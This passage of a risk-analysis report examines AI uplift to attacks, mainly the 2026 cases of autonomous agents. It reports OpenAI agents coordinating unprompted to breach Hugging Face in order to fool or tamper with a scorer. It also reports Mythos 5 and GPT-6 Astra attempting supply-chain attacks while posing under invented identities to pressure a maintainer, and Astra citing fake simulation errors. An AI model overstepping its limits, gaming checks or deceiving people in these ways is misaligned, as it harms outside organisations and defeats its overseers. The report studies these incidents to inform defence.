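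The operational score covers everything from buying supplies to avoiding the police, so it is not a measure of persuasion or hacking. It also rates only written plans, and no participant had to convince a real supplier or recruit a real accomplice. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all involved a lone attacker with $7,500, which left little room for a team. The experts rated each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so their ratings do not show how an early mistake might expose the plot later. The plans also left out messages to the public after an attack, where disinformation would be most likely to matter.

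### Whether the extra help is worth the extra risk

One reason to take these links seriously is that novices lack trained colleagues and restricted products, which better scientific advice doesn't supply. A plot can fail if either is missing. Someone who can get both by deception overcomes obstacles that the laboratory trials never tested.

The counterargument is that each link involves more people and leaves more evidence. A supplier keeps records, an intrusion may set off an alarm, and a recruit may confess. Even Biopreparat could not stay secret, because two of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Alibek in 1992, defected and told Western governments about it.

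Either side could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each member of a plot has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. One person then has a 90% chance of staying hidden, but a group of five has only a 59% chance. If four specialists raise the chance that an undetected plot works from 1% to 10%, the overall chance of success rises from 0.9% to 5.9%. If they raise it only from 5% to 7%, the overall chance falls from 4.5% to 4.1%. Recruiting is worthwhile only if the plotter's lack of skill is a bigger problem than the risk of being caught.

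The links probably matter least to the most and least capable actors. A state with a weapons programme already has scientists, spies and buyers, so a model mostly saves it time. A lone novice needs the most help but may be unable to manage a team or use what they steal. A group with some money and expertise but one or two important gaps could gain more than either. The Yemeni cell fits that description, though its weapons were conventional.

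On present evidence, theft is the best-supported route, because attackers have used a model to steal real weapons technology, but its value to a mass-casualty plot is unproven. Deceiving suppliers comes next, since it also has a recorded case, though the goods were less dangerous and Claude's role was largely clerical. The evidence for recruitment is weak because it comes from small legal acts, a dating scam and a Soviet programme that had no AI. Weakening the emergency response has the least direct support, but in a contagious outbreak it could add the most deaths.

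## What changes when the model acts as an agent

Every route described so far begins with a person who wants to do harm. Most of the evidence comes from assistants, which answer that person but leave them to do the work. Agents do more of the work themselves, and in 2026 some broke into other organisations' systems without being asked. The table compares five assumptions behind the earlier evidence with what agents did that year.

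| Assumption | What happened with agents in 2026 | What becomes of the earlier findings |
|---|---|---|
| A person intends the harm | Agents in an OpenAI test attacked an outside company without any instruction to do so | They never covered this risk |
| A person does most of the work | Agents carried out long attacks alone, though criminals still chose to launch theirs | Weakened |
| Skilled labour limits the scale of attacks | Agents took over a well-protected test network for a few hundred dollars | Weakened, at least where nobody is defending the network |
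| One model talks to one person | Agents worked together in large numbers, and one posed as several people to put pressure on a programmer | Limited reach still holds, but it doesn't protect individuals in key positions |
| Physical steps remain | Agents acted only on computers and online | Still holds |

### An attack that nobody ordered

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the case with METR at OpenAI's request. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and hundreds used the attack to obtain data.

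The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol probably accounted for about 5% of it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the exercises, but they wrongly expected the scorer to fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they wanted to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted answers to particular exercises, or login details that the group could share.

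These are apparent aims, since a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. But a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's own analysis reached a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The break-in was still serious. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the attack.

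None of the earlier studies could have predicted this, because they all measured help for a person with a harmful aim. Murray and colleagues' formula starts with the number of malicious actors, and if that number is zero, so is the expected harm. For an agent with an ordinary user, the formula needs a different start:

**expected harm per year = number of agent tasks × share in which the agent oversteps its limits × probability that the action succeeds × damage per success**

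Suppose companies give agents ten million tasks a year, agents overstep in one task in 100,000, and 1% of those cases lead to a break-in. That makes one break-in a year. If companies gave agents ten times as many tasks, there would be ten break-ins a year, even though the agents were just as reliable.

The formula gives an average, but a single event can depart far from it, as the Hugging Face case shows. One agent found a way in, and within hours hundreds of others were using it, so the agents' oversteps were not independent. A low average rate can therefore mean long quiet periods and an occasional very large incident.

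Safeguards against misuse address only part of the risk here. A developer can ban a criminal's account or train a model to refuse a request for an attack, but OpenAI's staff had no criminal purpose and had not requested this attack. OpenAI now says its safeguards must cover two pathways to severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Chin treats the model as the hazard, which suits a case with no malicious user rather well.

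### How often agents overstep

AISI had its own incident later in July, which gives a rough idea of how often such incidents happen under one set of conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges over 122 runs in total. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

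In the most serious of these, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity, which had by then gone on for up to three days.

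To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack, but OpenAI notes that they didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond what it was allowed to do. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

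AISI then built a simulation to test other models for the same behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a hard hacking exercise and appeared to have internet access. Other models simulated the network, the websites and the people, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. OpenAI's cyber filters were off again.

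GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the exercise and tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to set up a false identity, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

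The 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer, because the researchers designed the scenarios to draw out the behaviour and an ordinary customer's requests would also go through the filters. Clearer instructions also made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in four of 49 (8%). The fall is encouraging, but 8% is still a lot for something the instructions rule out.

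In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the user to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always got an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A person reading the questions could have said no.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This result and AISI's could both be correct, since AISI looked at one kind of violation in one kind of situation. A model can improve on average but get worse in the cases where a violation does the most damage.

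### Who does the work, and how much skill it takes

Before 2026, the best-known case of an agent doing most of an attack was GTG-1002, in which people still picked the targets and approved each major step. In November 2026 Google described a system that went further. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google called it the first system it had seen an attacker use to find and exploit software flaws without human intervention. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Someone had still built the system, and the criminal still set the goal and used the results, whereas in the Hugging Face case nobody had set the goal of an attack.

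Of the earlier findings, the one agents have weakened most is that hacking requires skilled labour. In RAND's trial, almost nobody with a chatbot completed the harder simulated attacks, but RAND's agents later solved all of them in under an hour each. Digital Today reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 took ten minutes and 22 seconds to complete a task that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

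The cyber ranges that models had beaten by the autumn of 2026 were imperfect evidence, because their builders had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. In December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

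At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, which is less than a criminal group would pay one specialist for a year. But the models would be unlikely to succeed as often against real companies. The range had automatic protection software but no security staff to respond to an alarm. The models' safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

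So an attacker without experts is now at much less of a disadvantage, especially against organisations that nobody is watching over. The attacker still has to get a capable model to do the work despite its safeguards, find a way into the network and finish before anyone reacts.

### Many agents, or one agent with many names

In the persuasion experiments, one model talked to one volunteer. The worry about agents is that thousands of them could work together to persuade a whole population. In 2025 Olejnik described such "swarms" only as a concept, but coordination between agents is no longer hypothetical. Large numbers of agents at OpenAI organised themselves without being told to. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had created.

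However, these agents were talking to each other, and they neither had nor sought a public audience. Automated influence operations already produce far more material than people read, and agents would add more posts without giving anyone more time to read them. The finding that persuasive models have limited reach still mostly holds as of 2026.

That limit doesn't apply to the maintainer's case, because the agent needed only one person's approval. The case also combines deception with hacking, which researchers have mostly studied separately. The agent tried to deceive the maintainer into approving a malicious change, and if the maintainer had agreed, the code could have reached everyone who installed the program. A supplier of dangerous materials is in a similar position, as is an official who has to judge whether a missile warning is real. The risk depends on how well these particular people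 resist deception, which experiments on the average voter don't measure.

One refusal is also weak evidence. If each maintainer independently had a 99% chance of refusing, an agent that approached 200 of them would still have an 87% chance of finding at least one who agreed. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

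Agents that overstep don't always seem to deceive people. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they went to great lengths to fool the scorer. This may be because few people were in a position to stop them. If so, deception may become more common as companies add human approval to the tasks they give agents. That would be a problem because human approval is one of the main protections available.

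### What still has to happen in the physical world

The agents in these cases did no work in a laboratory or workshop, or with industrial machines, so the evidence that a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back still stands. However, when SecureBio and RAND reviewed the laboratory trial, they found that some participants had failed because of a wrong choice they made at a computer. An agent might choose better, but it would still need someone to do the practical work.

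The physical steps in a plot limit how much an agent can raise the chance of success. Suppose a plot has five independent steps, three on a computer and two in a laboratory, and the plotters have a 50% chance of completing each one. An agent that made all three computer steps certain would raise the overall chance from about 3% to 25%, and a better agent could not raise it further. If the plotters had only a 5% chance at each laboratory step, the limit would be 0.25%.

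Computer attacks also still need a physical consequence to kill anyone. Agents could matter more here because they can work on many targets at once, perhaps including every hospital in a region, which would leave no nearby hospital to take in patients. Nobody has tested whether agents could do this against hospitals with working defences, and each hospital's backups would still have to fail.

### Whether the tests were too artificial

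A sceptic can fairly object that all of this happened in unusual conditions. Testers switched off safeguards, set nearly impossible exercises and told the models to carry out attacks. Anthropic had four incidents of its own in which Claude models reached real systems during tests. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. A model that treats a test as a simulation may be doing what it was told. Claude also reviewed 9.2 million other records flagged by a first scan and found no further incidents as serious. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

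The main reply is that the agents broke into real systems, whose owners had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Agents got into Hugging Face and, in Anthropic's tests, into the systems of three organisations. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Misconfiguration is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because ordinary companies often set up software badly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Few of its customers will be monitoring their agents more closely than OpenAI does.

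Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project only because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Researchers restarted the model from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that it launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. When the researchers first edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could hurt real people, the figure fell to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

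A clear warning mostly worked, which supports the sceptics, but only when the model received it before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated the strategy as already approved in its own progress notes, and later signs of harm made little difference.

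A model's statement that it is in a simulation may also be more of an excuse for an attack than the cause of it. Souly and colleagues accept that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of Astra's attacks. But Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also reported errors in the simulation that didn't exist, in one case insisting that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake.

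The sceptics are right that nobody can apply the rates from these tests to offices. Their case is weaker if they conclude that the behaviour occurs only in tests. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". That seems a reasonable description of an event that did limited damage and that the AI's developer failed to notice. The attack isn't evidence that agents can cause a catastrophe, and the large differences between models suggest that agents don't inevitably behave this way.

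### Choosing a fair baseline for an agent

The baseline for an assistant is usually a person with a search engine. An agent needs other comparisons, because it can replace the person as well as the search engine. Three are useful: the same task done by a person with an assistant, by a skilled team and by ordinary automation, meaning software that follows fixed rules. With invented numbers for one kind of break-in, they might look like this:

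| Who or what does the task | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary automation | 2% | $5 | $250 |
| Novice with an assistant | 10% | $400 | $4,000 |
| Skilled team | 90% | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Agent | 60% | $150 | $250 |

The agent is six times as likely as the novice to succeed and costs much less. It is less likely to succeed than the skilled team, but each success costs one-eightieth as much. It is thirty times as likely as ordinary automation to succeed at any one target, but no cheaper per success. The agent would therefore greatly help someone determined to get into one particular hospital, but a criminal who doesn't care whom they rob would gain nothing from it until the easy victims ran out.

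The right comparison therefore depends on who would otherwise do the work. For novices, who already have chatbots, the baseline is a person using one, and for states and rich criminal groups it is a skilled team. People most often forget a third baseline, ordinary automation. Software has long been able to act without human direction. NotPetya, for example, spread around the world with no language model and nobody steering it. An agent can also deal with obstacles that its user didn't foresee, and a comparison with automation would show how much that ability matters.

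Existing evidence covers these comparisons only partly. RAND's two studies come closest to the first, but the agents ran on newer models than the people used. For the second, AISI has estimated how long an expert would need, such as 20 hours for its range "The Last Ones", but these estimates are for one expert and don't replace a trial with a team. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

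A fair trial would give the agent and the human team the same starting access, time limit and defenders. If a mistake let the agent start further inside the network, as happened in Zero Energy, the human team would have to start there too. The researchers would also need to count failed attempts and the hours people spend setting up the agent and checking its results. GTG-1002's operators had to check everything their model reported finding, so leaving out their time would understate the agent's cost.

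Assessing harm without a malicious user requires the same three comparisons, applied to a legitimate task. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, but AISI's exercise included only models, so there is no figure for professional testers given the same faulty instructions and open internet access. Presumably, most of them would not invent identities to pressure a stranger. A person working with an assistant sees each suggestion before acting on it and can stop. A fixed script can hit the wrong system by mistake, but it can't come up with a new method when the first one fails.

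The comparison also depends on how often people would use each option. If an agent were half as likely as a human team to overstep on any one task, but companies gave it a hundred times as many tasks, it would cause fifty times as many incidents.
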